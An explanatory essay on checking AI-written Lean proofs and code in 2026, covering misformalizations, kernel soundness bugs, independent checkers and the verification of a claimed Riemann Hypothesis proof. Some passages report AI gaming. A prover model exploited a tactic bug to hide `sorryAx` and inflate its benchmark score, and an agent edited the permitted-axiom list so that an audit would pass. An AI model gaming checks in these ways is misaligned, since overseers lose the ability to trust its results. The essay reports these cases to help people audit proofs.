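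*Security flaws* persist, but the early figure of 40% is no longer a useful guide to how common they are. In Liu's sample, AI-written commits introduced about 1.5 times as many security problems as they fixed. Many of these were risky patterns that an attacker could exploit only under certain conditions. Mao and colleagues found no overall difference in serious alerts between AI and human code. If that holds more widely, a company that triples its code output with the same rate of serious flaws per line will have three times as many to find.

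*Needless length* has never been measured well. AI-written functions are often shorter than human ones, but the median AI-written change at Tran's company was much longer. Neither figure shows whether the code was longer than it had to be. Judging that requires knowing a shorter way to do the same job in the same project, and METR's maintainers are among the few people who have assessed AI-written work with that knowledge. Unused parameters are one kind of excess that static analysis can count. Improta and colleagues found 213,264 in one model's Python code and about 27,000 in the human originals. But they had told the models which parameters each function must accept, so a model that left out part of the original's work was bound to leave some unused.

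*Wrong but plausible answers* are probably less common, since agents can test their work and AI-written changes at He's company were merged as often as others of the same size. The four code-quality studies can't confirm this, because static analysis can detect an undefined variable but not a payroll program that pays the wrong people. The share of all pull requests that He's company merged fell from 91% to 85%, which the researchers call essentially flat. But the share not merged rose from 9% to 15%, and they don't report how much of the unmerged work was wrong.

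## Early and mid-2026: proof checkers tested by AI

A machine-checked proof can rule out errors that static analysis misses, but only if the formal statement is right and the checker works. AI systems tested both conditions during 2026 by writing proofs that Lean accepted but that didn't show what people wanted to prove, and by helping people find bugs in Lean's kernel.

### From a Lean file to an accepted theorem

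A complete Lean file can be very short, as in this example from de Moura's *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*:

```
def large : Nat := 38
theorem large_lt : 37 < large := by decide
```

The first line defines a natural number called `large`. The second states that 37 is less than `large` and then proves it. The proof is a single *tactic*, a command for building a proof, and `decide` works by calculating the answer. The file becomes an accepted theorem in five steps:

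1. The *frontend*, the part of Lean that reads files, works out what each symbol means. Here it settles that 37 is a natural number and not a real number.
2. The frontend runs the tactic, which produces a complete proof in Lean's core language.
3. The kernel checks that this proof establishes the formal statement.
4. If it does, Lean adds the theorem to its stock of accepted results, which later proofs can use.
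5. The user runs the command `#print axioms`, which lists every axiom behind the proof, including those it inherits from other theorems.

An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Most Lean mathematics uses only three axioms. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other, the second lets mathematicians pick an element from any non-empty collection, and the third lets them treat related objects as equal.

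Anyone who believes the theorem relies on five things:

| What has to be right | How it can fail | What can reveal the failure |
|---|---|---|
| The formal statement | it says less than its author intended | a reader who knows the subject |
| The definitions beneath it | a definition covers only trivial cases | a reader, or a proof that a real example fits |
| The axioms | one of them assumes the result | the axiom list |
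| The kernel | a bug lets a false step through | an independent checker |
| The compiler, operating system and hardware | the kernel runs incorrectly | another checker on another machine |

### Proofs that assume their result

People who write Lean often mark a gap in a proof with the word `sorry` and fill it later. Lean then accepts the theorem provisionally, prints a warning, and records that the theorem depends on `sorryAx`, an axiom that can "prove" anything.

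*Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026) tested three language models trained to write Lean proofs. One of them, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, seemed to solve 44 of the 659 competition problems in PutnamBench when a search procedure guided its 128 attempts at each. All 44 proofs compiled, and a scan for the word `sorry` found nothing. But printing the axioms showed that 19 of the proofs depended on `sorryAx`, so the true score was 25. With 128 attempts and no search procedure, 8 of 18 proofs failed the same audit.

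The cause was a bug in `apply?`, a tactic that searches the library for a useful theorem. It sometimes left a gap in the proof without printing the usual warning. DeepSeek had already reported that its model exploited this bug, and *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) warns that models trained by reinforcement learning will find any loophole that increases their reward. Lean fixed the bug in version 4.20.0, but Vamshi and Yang used 4.15.0. They found no proofs with this gap from the other two models, and none from DeepSeek's model on three other benchmarks. The figure of 19 in 44 therefore applies to one model on one benchmark with old software, but it is still a good reason to print the axioms every time, which takes one line.

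An agent can also tamper with the audit. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a project in which an automatic check compared each theorem's axioms with a list of permitted ones. When the check failed, an agent added `sorry` to the list to make the check pass. Another audit caught the change fourteen minutes later, and the project restored the list and proved the missing lemma. The project recorded no other such case. A list of permitted axioms should be kept where the agent writing the proof can't edit it.

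### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

The axiom list can't reveal a *misformalization*, a formal statement that differs from the intended one. *Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) gives an example in which someone asks a model to formalize "3/2 = 1.5", and the model doesn't specify that the numbers are real. Lean treats 3 and 2 as natural numbers, for which division rounds down, so the model ends up with a correct proof of a different statement, 3/2 = 1.

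*Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (2026) describes a theorem about charged particles that an AI agent formalized in ten days under a mathematician's supervision. The theorem was supposed to cover *smooth* functions, which have derivatives of every order, but the symbol the agent used means *analytic* in Mathlib, a much stricter condition. Neither the agent nor the mathematician noticed. Sébastien Gouëzel, a Mathlib maintainer, saw the error immediately after the announcement. It was in the only line he had checked, and he asked "how many others are there?" The original theorem was true but covered fewer cases than intended, and the repaired version is stronger because it assumes less.

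In another project, a definition went wrong in a way that left a theorem with no content at all. Miller (2026), in *A Formalization of the Mean-Field Derivation of the Vlasov Equation*, directed an AI system that formalized how the motion of many particles leads to a single equation for their average behaviour. A *weak solution* of such an equation is one that balances when mathematicians test it against every function φ in some class:

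> rate of change of the average of φ = the value that the equation predicts for φ

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports that the class of test functions contained only the zero function. Both sides of the equation are then zero whatever the particles do, so everything counts as a weak solution. Lean accepted the file, and a person found the error by reading the definition. The confusion between smooth and analytic would have this effect, because test functions must vanish outside a bounded region and the only analytic function that does so is zero everywhere.

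A theorem can also assume too much. *A fully Lean-verified quadratic lower bound on the border determinantal complexity* (2026) warns that a theorem of the form "if the desired bound holds, then the desired conclusion holds" can pass with only the three standard axioms. Jones (2026) complains in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs* that models replace a problem with an easier one without showing that the two are equivalent.

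Nobody knows how common these errors are overall, but they are common where people have looked. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a research swarm in which Lean accepted 34 of 71 tasks because of a shortcut in a definition. They also cite a 2025 benchmark for which models translated problems into Lean. An automatic filter for meaning rejected most of the translations that Lean had accepted, and experts then found more errors in the rest.

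A reader doesn't have to check everything. Yanahama and Sannai wrote a tool that starts from a theorem and lists the project's own declarations that could change what the theorem means. It keeps whatever appears in a statement or a definition and skips whatever appears only inside a theorem's proof, since the kernel checks that part. For Carleson's theorem on Fourier series, this cut the list from 1,963 declarations to 5. For a theorem about Brownian motion, it cut the list from 227 to 14. In a cryptography project made up mostly of definitions, one list only fell from 9 to 8. These counts don't measure review time, and the tool assumes Mathlib's definitions are correct. Another useful check is to prove that a real example meets all of a theorem's conditions. Gouëzel suggested this for the particle theorem, which had twelve conditions.

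### The Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. It has been open for nearly a century.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean proof that the conjecture is false. The proof contained no `sorry`, and Lean's kernel accepted it. A week-old version of Nanoda, the main independent checker for Lean, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, also accepted it. De Moura explained in a postmortem what had happened, and skybrian quotes it at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

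On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's proof to a short proof of `False`, a statement that should have no proof. Any statement follows from `False`, so someone could have used the same bug to "prove" the Collatz conjecture or its negation. Gopinathan reported the bug, and the Lean team posted a fix an hour later. Joachim Breitner reviewed the fix and suggested improvements, and a corrected version of Lean came out the same day.

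The bug was a missing check on certain definitions. Lean users define a new type of object by listing the ways to build one. A family tree, for instance, might consist of a name and a list of smaller family trees. Because this definition refers to a list of the type it defines, the kernel first generates a simpler auxiliary type to stand in for the list. If a type had a parameter that none of its parts used, the auxiliary type omitted that parameter, and the kernel never checked the expression the author had supplied for it. The kernel could therefore accept an expression of the wrong type, which could lead to a proof of `False`.

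Lean's frontend does make this check, so an ordinary definition could not trigger the bug. The file had to contain a program that sent the definition directly to the kernel. According to the postmortem, the fault lay in the implementation, not in Lean's logic.

Nanoda did check the expression that Lean ignored, but an unrelated bug meant it didn't verify the type name in expressions that extract one component of an object. Jeremy Chen had reported this bug, and it was fixed a week before anyone reported the Lean bug. In Kumar's proof, the expression that Lean ignored was one that Nanoda wrongly accepted before the fix. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the Nanoda report. Breitner suggested that both bugs came to light that month because models had become strong enough to find them.

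The Collatz case was easy to notice because people scrutinize claimed refutations of famous conjectures. The same bug, used to prove a false lemma in the middle of a long proof, would have attracted far less attention.

### Kernel bugs and bugs elsewhere

The Collatz bug followed another kernel bug that July, described in Lean's release notes (2026) for 22 July. Patrick Hulin had found it with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The earlier bug could also make the kernel accept any theorem, but only if a hostile program was running in the same process, and such a program already had simpler ways to cheat.

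The release notes for Lean 4.33.0, from 10 August, list three further soundness bugs and a possible fourth, but not who found them. Lean's release notes from 14 September describe three soundness issues uncovered by "AI adversarial testing" and fixed in the new version. According to *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026), OpenAI reported these three issues, and one of its agents used one of them to write two separate proofs of `False`.

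Nobody ever reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version. That may be as much because few people were looking as because the code was good. Other proof assistants have had such bugs too. Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, writes in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* that people have found them in Isabelle and that a monstrous new one could turn up tomorrow.

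Other bugs were outside the kernel. Lean can compile a function to run quickly, and a tactic called `native_decide` lets a proof accept the compiled program's answer without the kernel repeating the calculation. The security company Trail of Bits, while experimenting with GPT-5.6 for code review, found a function whose compiled code disagreed with its logical definition. The function cuts a piece out of a text. If the piece starts far beyond the end of the text, the logical definition gives an empty result, but the compiled code returned the whole text. Together, the two results imply that an empty text equals a non-empty one. The company used this contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, as it recounts in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026).

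The trick was immediately visible in the axiom list, because `native_decide` adds its own axiom. A Lean developer opened a fix for part of the problem about 90 minutes after the report, and another developer fixed the rest within five days.

Some legitimate proofs need `native_decide` because the kernel would take too long. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) uses it for huge calculations and states that readers must therefore trust Lean's compiler, a C compiler and an arithmetic library as well as the kernel. Mathlib doesn't accept such proofs. The paper also describes a new weakness: Lean doesn't check that the compiled code comes from the current definition, and the project used an outdated copy of a toy program to obtain a proof of `False`. As a safeguard, the project selected 744 batches of calculations, about 1% of the total, and reran 382 of them by a method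 that avoids the compiled library but is 45 to 200 times slower.

### Comparator, second checkers and verified checkers

A person who receives a Lean proof from a stranger, or from a model that gets a reward for passing, shouldn't simply open the file and look for an error message. The organization that develops Lean maintains a tool for this situation, called *comparator*. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark that uses it, explains how it works:

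1. Someone writes a trusted file with the theorem's statement and no proof.
2. Comparator compiles the trusted file and the submission separately, each in an isolated sandbox.
3. It checks that the two statements are identical, along with every definition they depend on.
4. It rejects any axiom that isn't on the permitted list.
5. It runs the whole submission through a fresh copy of the kernel and ignores anything the submitter's own software reported.

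This stops the hidden `sorry`, the edited axiom list and the contradiction about empty texts. It also stopped Hulin's bug, because the hostile program no longer shares a process with the kernel. *Imaginary quadratic fields of class number at most 2000* (2026) illustrates the third step. When the project changed a constant in the trusted statement from 0.0005811 to 0.0005812, comparator rejected the proof. By its own account, the project reused some files compiled outside the sandbox, which would weaken the guarantee if the author were dishonest.

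Comparator doesn't protect against errors in the trusted statement, and it relies on the kernel. It missed the Collatz bug, as documented in Lean's release notes, and one of the bugs fixed in Lean in August.

An independent checker covers that weakness. Lean's slides of June 2026 list Nanoda, lean4lean and nanobruijn as alternatives to the official kernel, and a public website called the Kernel Arena runs new checkers on a shared set of tests. A second checker helps more when its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. If two such checkers each miss one false proof in a thousand, both will miss only one in a million. But mistakes are often related. For example, lean4lean also had the Collatz bug, because its author had translated that part from the official kernel. Nanoda didn't have the bug, so it was more useful as a second checker. The calculation also fails when someone searches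 for a false proof that both checkers accept. They need a bug in each checker and a way to combine the two, as in Kumar's proof. This is much harder than finding one bug, but models are getting better at it, so people who rely on a second checker have to keep both up to date.

A stronger remedy is to prove the checker correct. *Keel* (2026) does this for a small checker that decides whether Linux may run certain programs inside the core of the operating system. Each program comes with a safety certificate, which Keel checks. Keel's developers used Claude Code and Google's Gemini 4 Argon to write Lean proofs that its reasoning is sound, that it doesn't leak memory, and that its running time grows only in proportion to the size of its input. The developers also found bugs in the existing C program that Keel is meant to replace.

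A proof of this kind for Lean's own kernel would rule out missing checks like the one in July. It couldn't show that Lean's logic is consistent, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem no consistent theory of this strength can prove its own consistency. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* adds that for a claim of the form "no number is a counterexample", a reader has to assume only that the logic is consistent. More complicated claims need the stronger assumption that Lean's logic proves only truths. None of the 2026 bugs described here cast doubt on the logic itself.

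### Does checking only move the trust elsewhere?

DeMillo and Lipton, who co-wrote the 1979 paper on social processes, see these bugs as confirming its argument. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), they write that formal verification has hidden the need for trust behind software rather than removing it. They say that a mathematician who accepts a Lean proof must trust the model's reasoning, its translation into Lean, the compiler and the kernel, and that Thompson's lecture showed that such a chain has no end.

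DeMillo and Lipton's list is too long. Nobody has to trust the model's reasoning, because a mistake in it produces a proof that the kernel rejects. The translation matters only for the statement and its definitions, which people can read. The compiler and the kernel do belong on the list, but they are the same for every proof. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, according to Trail of Bits, whereas DeMillo and Lipton put the kernel at thousands of lines. So the trust does move, but to something that many people can examine and attack. A repair to the kernel also benefits every later proof, while a referee who finds an error improves only one paper.

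DeMillo and Lipton also say that Nanoda failed because of "shared architectural blind spots". But according to the postmortem, Nanoda checked the expression that Lean had missed and failed for a different reason. lean4lean would have been a fairer example.

They are more persuasive about what they call a "Single Point of Collapse". Referees make different mistakes, but thousands of proofs could share one kernel bug. If a false theorem entered a library like Mathlib, anyone could use it to prove anything. Second checkers and fast rechecking reduce this danger. On the Kernel Arena, Lean's *Checker "kiota"* page shows that this new checker, written from scratch, checked all of Mathlib in about 37 minutes. After a bug is fixed, people can recheck an entire library to see whether any proof relied on it, whereas a journal could not referee all its past papers again so quickly.

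As in 1979, the objection about specifications is the hardest to answer. DeMillo and Lipton point out that an open problem may need a large and delicate set of definitions, and that a model can prove a trivial version of the problem if it gets one of them wrong. The collapsed class of test functions was this kind of error, and a second kernel would have accepted it too. They also object, rightly, to a claim on Lean's home page that its kernel "guarantees absolute correctness", when it guarantees much less.

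### Programs that come with proofs

Models can now write a program together with a proof that it meets its specification. In one project, ten agents working on their own built lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved theorems about it in Lean. The main theorem is:

> For all data *d* smaller than one gigabyte, decompress(compress(*d*)) = *d*.

This statement is clear, but it leaves a lot out. Two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy it without compressing anything, so lean-zip also has proofs about the compression format.

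kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break it. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation, so that a Claude agent wouldn't know that anyone had verified the code, and told it to look for faults. The agent relied mainly on *fuzzing*, which means running a program on huge numbers of strange inputs. After about 19 hours and 105 million runs it had found two bugs:

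- **A memory error in Lean's runtime**, the C++ code that supports every compiled Lean program. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + *n*. If *n* is the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wraps round to 23, and the program then writes far more than 23 bytes into the space. This affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time.
- **A crash in the part that opens zip archives.** A file of 156 bytes could claim to contain several exabytes, and lean-zip would try to reserve that much memory. The agents had proved nothing about this part.

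Neither bug contradicts a theorem. The first was in software that every Lean proof about a running program assumes is correct, and the second was in code that had no specification. The verified code had no memory errors, a result similar to Csmith's for the verified part of CompCert. The proofs only partly explain this, because Lean's type system prevents most memory errors in any program, and the unverified archive code had none of its own either.

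*CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes a later, larger experiment in which parallel coding agents translated the CompCert compiler itself from Coq, now called Rocq, into Lean in six weeks. The first full audit found that what appeared to be a build of the whole project had compiled only one top-level file, because that file imported none of the translated ones. It also found 1,091 propositions that had turned into `True`, which is trivial to prove. The team restored them before relying on any further checks. When the team accepted the translation as a basis for the remaining work, 170 of the 4,908 items that needed proofs were complete. No machine-checked proof shows that the Lean version matches the original, so the team had to judge this by reading the source and comparing how the two versions behaved.

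*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) extends the approach to hardware. No person reviews any of its proofs. Lean's kernel checks the step from the specification to the design files. Two later steps connect those files to the chip's circuit, and they rely on other software because no general tool can bring such circuit descriptions into Lean. Three agents built the project's three checkers, which disagreed twice before the project reconciled them. These disagreements are a reason to have several checkers, but they also show that a chain of proofs can depend on steps that no kernel has checked.

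The evidence on all three projects comes from people who built or tested them, and none of it includes a success rate over a representative sample of programs. The projects do ease the 1979 worry about how much work verification takes, since ten agents can now prove theorems about a whole compression library. But someone still has to decide which parts of a program need a theorem. In lean-zip, the archive code had no theorems, although it reads files from untrusted sources.

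## Autumn 2026: proofs that nobody has read in full

By September 2026 mathematicians were using Lean to claim theorems as well as to check them. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) compared a Lean proof to a time-stamp because it lets people claim a theorem before writing it up in a form others can follow. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University held back a result because Lean hadn't verified it yet. Over the next three months AI systems produced hundreds of new results and a proof of the best-known open problem in mathematics, far more than anyone could read in that time.

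### OpenAI's October release

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, 2026). OpenAI had also used the model for its September claim about the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down.

Reports of the release's size differ, probably because they count different things. The figure of 722 is the number of manuscripts. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Quanta Magazine counted 377 results, most of them from a single prompt. The newsletter Understanding AI counted 706 significant results. Quanta's figure may be so much lower because one result can fill several manuscripts.

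Many of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs. OpenAI said that results without a Lean proof could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). But a Lean proof also needs checking by someone other than its author. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who works on formal proofs, noted on 12 November that nobody had yet run the usual tests on many of the October results.

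A valid Lean proof may not support the manuscript released with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argued this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, which Torres summarises, after finding that the Lean proof OpenAI released with its Navier–Stokes result did not correspond to the written one. Suppose a manuscript's argument for a true theorem has a mistake on page 12, and a model asked to translate it into Lean finds a different argument that works. Lean's kernel accepts the theorem, but the mistake is still in the manuscript, and anyone who learns the method from it will learn the mistake.

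Someone also has to read the definitions. Guu (2026), in *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized*, argues that it is unreasonable to expect readers to trace every definition in releases as large as OpenAI's. Even at one hour per manuscript, an expert would need 18 forty-hour weeks to check the statements and definitions in all 722.

### The Riemann Hypothesis

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, posted a four-page note on his website. He wrote that he believed he had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, working with Claude. He published a Lean proof of about 17 million lines but no paper.

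The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function. For numbers *s* greater than 1 it is the sum

> ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

and mathematicians extend it to every complex number except 1. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which they call the trivial zeros. Riemann proposed that every other zero has real part 1/2. If so, the number of primes up to *x* differs from a standard estimate by an amount that grows only slightly faster than √*x*.

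Alpöge's note lists 20 steps dated from 6 October to 16 November, according to Xataka's *Han resuelto la conjetura de Riemann, uno de los mayores problemas matemáticos*. Alpöge chose the direction and the analogies to pursue, but he writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

He describes the argument as a descendant of Stepanov's proof of a related theorem about curves over finite number systems. Stepanov built a polynomial that vanishes many times at every point of a curve. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if it vanishes ten times at each point, there are at most 100 points. Divisibility can play a similar role for whole numbers, which have no obvious equivalent of vanishing ten times. A nonzero whole number divisible by 2^10 must be at least 1,024 in size.

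Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes Michael Rubinstein's analysis, according to which the new proof constructs objects whose high divisibility conflicts with a limit on their size. The construction is a long chain of *theta lifts*, operations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. Alpöge credits Claude with the idea of making the chain about √*X* links long for a sum over primes up to *X*.

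*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide linked to the Lean code, explains how this leads to the hypothesis. The hard part of the proof gives an upper limit of *x*^(1/2 + 9ε) on a weighted sum over primes, where ε can be as small as one likes. The limit holds only for certain ranges of *x*, from some number *Y* to *Y*^1.5, but such ranges exist for arbitrarily large *Y*.

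Each zero of the zeta function adds a wave to this sum. A zero with real part 0.6 would add a wave whose height grows like *x*^0.6, which would eventually exceed the limit for ε = 0.01, *x*^0.59. The same reasoning rules out any real part above 1/2, and a symmetry of the zeta function then rules out zeros on the other side.

The announcement came a day after Anthropic's stock-market debut, and Alpöge called the timing "horrible". Anthropic had an interest in the result, but the people who checked the proof didn't have to rely on anything the company said.

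### Buzzard's four questions

Buzzard's post of 12 November set out four questions to ask about any Lean proof written by AI. In a joint statement on 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities used these questions as criteria and expressed "full confidence" that the proof was correct. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints the statement.

| Question | What people checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
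| Does the formal statement say what the informal one says? | Mathlib's existing definition of the hypothesis | experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it |
| Does the code compile? | all 175,187 files | dozens of people compiled them without errors |
| Does the code prove that statement? | a new file with only the statement, compared with Alpöge's theorem | two separate tools found an exact match |
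| Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean? | a raw export of the proof | several independent checkers accepted it |

**The formal statement.** Alpöge used a definition that was already in Mathlib, so neither he nor Claude could have weakened it. In words, it reads:

> For every complex number *s* with ζ(*s*) = 0, if *s* is not −2, −4, −6 and so on, and *s* is not 1, then the real part of *s* is 1/2.

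The exception for 1 is harmless. The zeta function is undefined at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value for every input, so Mathlib assigns one.

A reader who doesn't trust Mathlib's zeta function has another option. Volunteers combined the proof with earlier Lean work to prove Robin's inequality, as Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recounts. It says that the divisors of any whole number *n* above 5,040 add up to less than

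> e^γ × *n* × log log *n*

where e^γ is about 1.781. For *n* = 10,080 the divisors add up to 39,312 and the limit is about 39,878. This inequality is equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis but doesn't mention the zeta function, so a mistake in Mathlib's definition of that function could not make it mean something else.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT and Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo each compiled the whole library, and Sutherland kept a public log of the checks. The library was 17,374,215 lines long, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). Rubinstein also confirmed, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

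People on different computers obtained the same export file of 61,570,595,788 bytes. Sutherland's log includes a build in a sandbox without network access that produced an identical file. The checkers read only this export, so no hostile program in the source can reach them.

A library can contain a correct definition and still prove something else under a similar name. To rule this out, the community wrote a file that states the hypothesis and imports only Mathlib, then compared it with Alpöge's theorem using comparator and a function of another checker, con-leche.

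**Bugs in the checker.** Maier points out that some of the code bypasses the checks in Lean's frontend, which leaves the kernel as the only safeguard. The false Collatz proof in July had also worked by sending a definition directly to the kernel, so it mattered that other checkers examined this proof too:

| Checker | Outcome by 22 November | Does the joint statement claim a proof of its soundness? |
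|---|---|---|
| Lean's kernel | accepted every file one at a time | no |
| nanoda | accepted the export in about 28 minutes | no |
| lean4lean | accepted every file, five of them only after Sutherland raised a computing limit | no |
| con-leche | accepted the export in about 3 minutes | yes |
| con-ron | accepted the export | yes |

Press accounts disagree about which checkers are formally verified. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* names nanoda and con-leche. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) names con-leche and con-ron, in line with the joint statement. Mint is almost certainly right, because nanoda accepted the false Collatz proof in July through a bug that a proof of its soundness would have ruled out.

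The proofs about con-leche and con-ron show that neither checker can accept a false theorem if ordinary set theory is sound. The proofs therefore also guard against a flaw in Lean's logic, which another copy of the same kernel would not do. They can't rule out a fault in the computer that runs the checker, but several people used different machines.

Some runs were still going when the communities published their statement, so it was slightly premature in listing Lean's own kernel among the checkers that had accepted the export. According to Maier, that kernel had accepted all the files separately, but its run over the complete export had not finished by the morning of 22 November. Comparator had matched the theorem statements but was still checking the proof, and Buzzard had said he was waiting for that result. These unfinished runs hardly affect the case for the proof, because two verified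 checkers had already accepted the export. Sutherland told Scientific American that the chance of anything "fishy" was "approximately zero".

The other four main theorems are versions of the *generalized* Riemann Hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. Mathematicians often use the same name for a claim about much broader families of functions, which this proof doesn't settle.

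### 58,000 hours of reading

Understanding AI suggests that 17 million lines is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. At 300 lines an hour, the middle of the range for careful code review, one person would need about 58,000 hours, or 29 years of full-time work, to read it once. It would probably take longer, because the recommended rate is based on ordinary programs and Alpöge's code has no comments.

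Most of the early complaints about AI-written code apply to this proof. On 23 November Alpöge wrote on X that "the Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles", as Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports. He accepted criticism of its quality and organisation and said he should have cleaned it up. The proof is hard to learn from because of the mess, but the theorem is no less certain.

Alpöge also withdrew a claim about the proof's length. His note had described a written version of more than 250,000 pages, which he chose not to publish, so readers had to trust him on the page count even though they could check the proof themselves. Newspapers repeated the number, and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester said that it surprised him more than the proof did. Alpöge then said it was a joke and apologised. He apparently based the figure on the length of the Lean code, at about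 70 lines per page.

### Masullo's 940 pages

On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalized hypothesis. Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, had worked on it for almost 12 years without AI. Vakil had planned to release the draft a year later. In a press report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, Masullo said the draft was "in no way in a state that is fit for submission or dissemination".

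Brian Conrad of Stanford, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, had been reading the draft for months. In the same report, he described it as credible and without major gaps. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they found with the help of AI models.

These reports don't show that Masullo's approach fails, because an AI model can be wrong about a gap, and gaps in an unfinished draft may be easy to fill. But the reports do illustrate how AI can help with prose proofs. A model can go through 940 pages in an afternoon and point an expert to possible gaps. Even if all of its objections are mistaken, someone still has to decide whether the rest of the draft is right. Masullo can at least answer questions about what he meant. Alpöge's proof was certified within about a day, although he says he hasn't mastered large parts of it.

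### Shorter proofs and first explanations

Alpöge expected others to simplify the argument enormously, and they began to do so within days. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two shorter versions that they had made with Claude, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Excluding comments and blank lines, the more compact version has about 76,000 lines and the one meant to be more readable has about 300,000. With comments and blank lines, the totals are 113,000 and 477,000, according to HeadTopics' *Riemann hypothesis*.

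Both versions prove the same theorems as the original. Rubinstein finished checking the compact one on 26 November and found no errors, and Sutherland's checks also succeeded.

The original was about 230 times as long as the compact version, an unusually clear measurement of needless length that the studies of AI-written code could not provide. Sernau's team could cut far more than a programmer would normally dare to, because they could check after each change that the theorems still held. Few ordinary programs have a specification complete enough for such checks.

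At 300 lines an hour, the compact version would take about 250 hours to read and the readable version about 1,000. The readable version is four times as long, presumably because of its explanations and smaller steps. A mathematician who reads either one still has to figure out why the argument works.

Several people are trying to explain it in ordinary mathematical language:

- **Rubinstein** posted a 164-page draft on 21 November and a 265-page version the next day, written with Claude, Codex and Gemini. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, then reduces that inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses. It doesn't fully prove any of the thirteen.
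- **Two longer accounts** have 1,687 and 1,155 pages. AI did much of the writing, and Root.cz reports that no one has fully reviewed either of them independently.
- **Olga Holtz** posted a short derivation on 2 December. Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, follows the Lean proof, Sernau's simplification and Rubinstein's account, but states that she does not derive one of the necessary arithmetic bounds.

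Rubinstein and Holtz both say clearly what is missing, and in each case it is close to the core of the proof. The step from the main inequality to the hypothesis is fairly easy to explain, but the inequality depends on the long chain of theta lifts and on results from many parts of number theory. The two longer accounts may cover that part, but Lean's guarantee doesn't extend to them. As with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes manuscript, a model can write a faulty explanation of a correct formal proof.

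Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London told WIRED that mathematicians working together could probably produce a readable proof of under 10,000 pages, and perhaps under 1,000. HeadTopics' *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している* summarises the interview.

On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced an extension of the method to further relatives of the zeta function. An independent check confirmed that the code compiles and uses exactly three extra axioms, which stand for published theorems that Axiom did not formalize. Until someone compares those axioms with the theorems, the extension is less secure than the original.

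### Is a checked proof enough?

A proof that nobody has read in full is enough for some purposes. Maier notes that thousands of published results assume the Riemann Hypothesis. Those that need only the version in Alpöge's proof no longer depend on an unproved assumption, and the mathematicians who published them don't have to understand why that version is true.

But most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis, and many wanted a proof for what it would teach them. In March Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at UCLA, had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that people prize such problems partly because they expect a solution to need new mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University told Quanta that science is about asking why, and that this proof doesn't answer that question at all. The Algorithmic Bridge quotes him in *AI Just Cracked the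 Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

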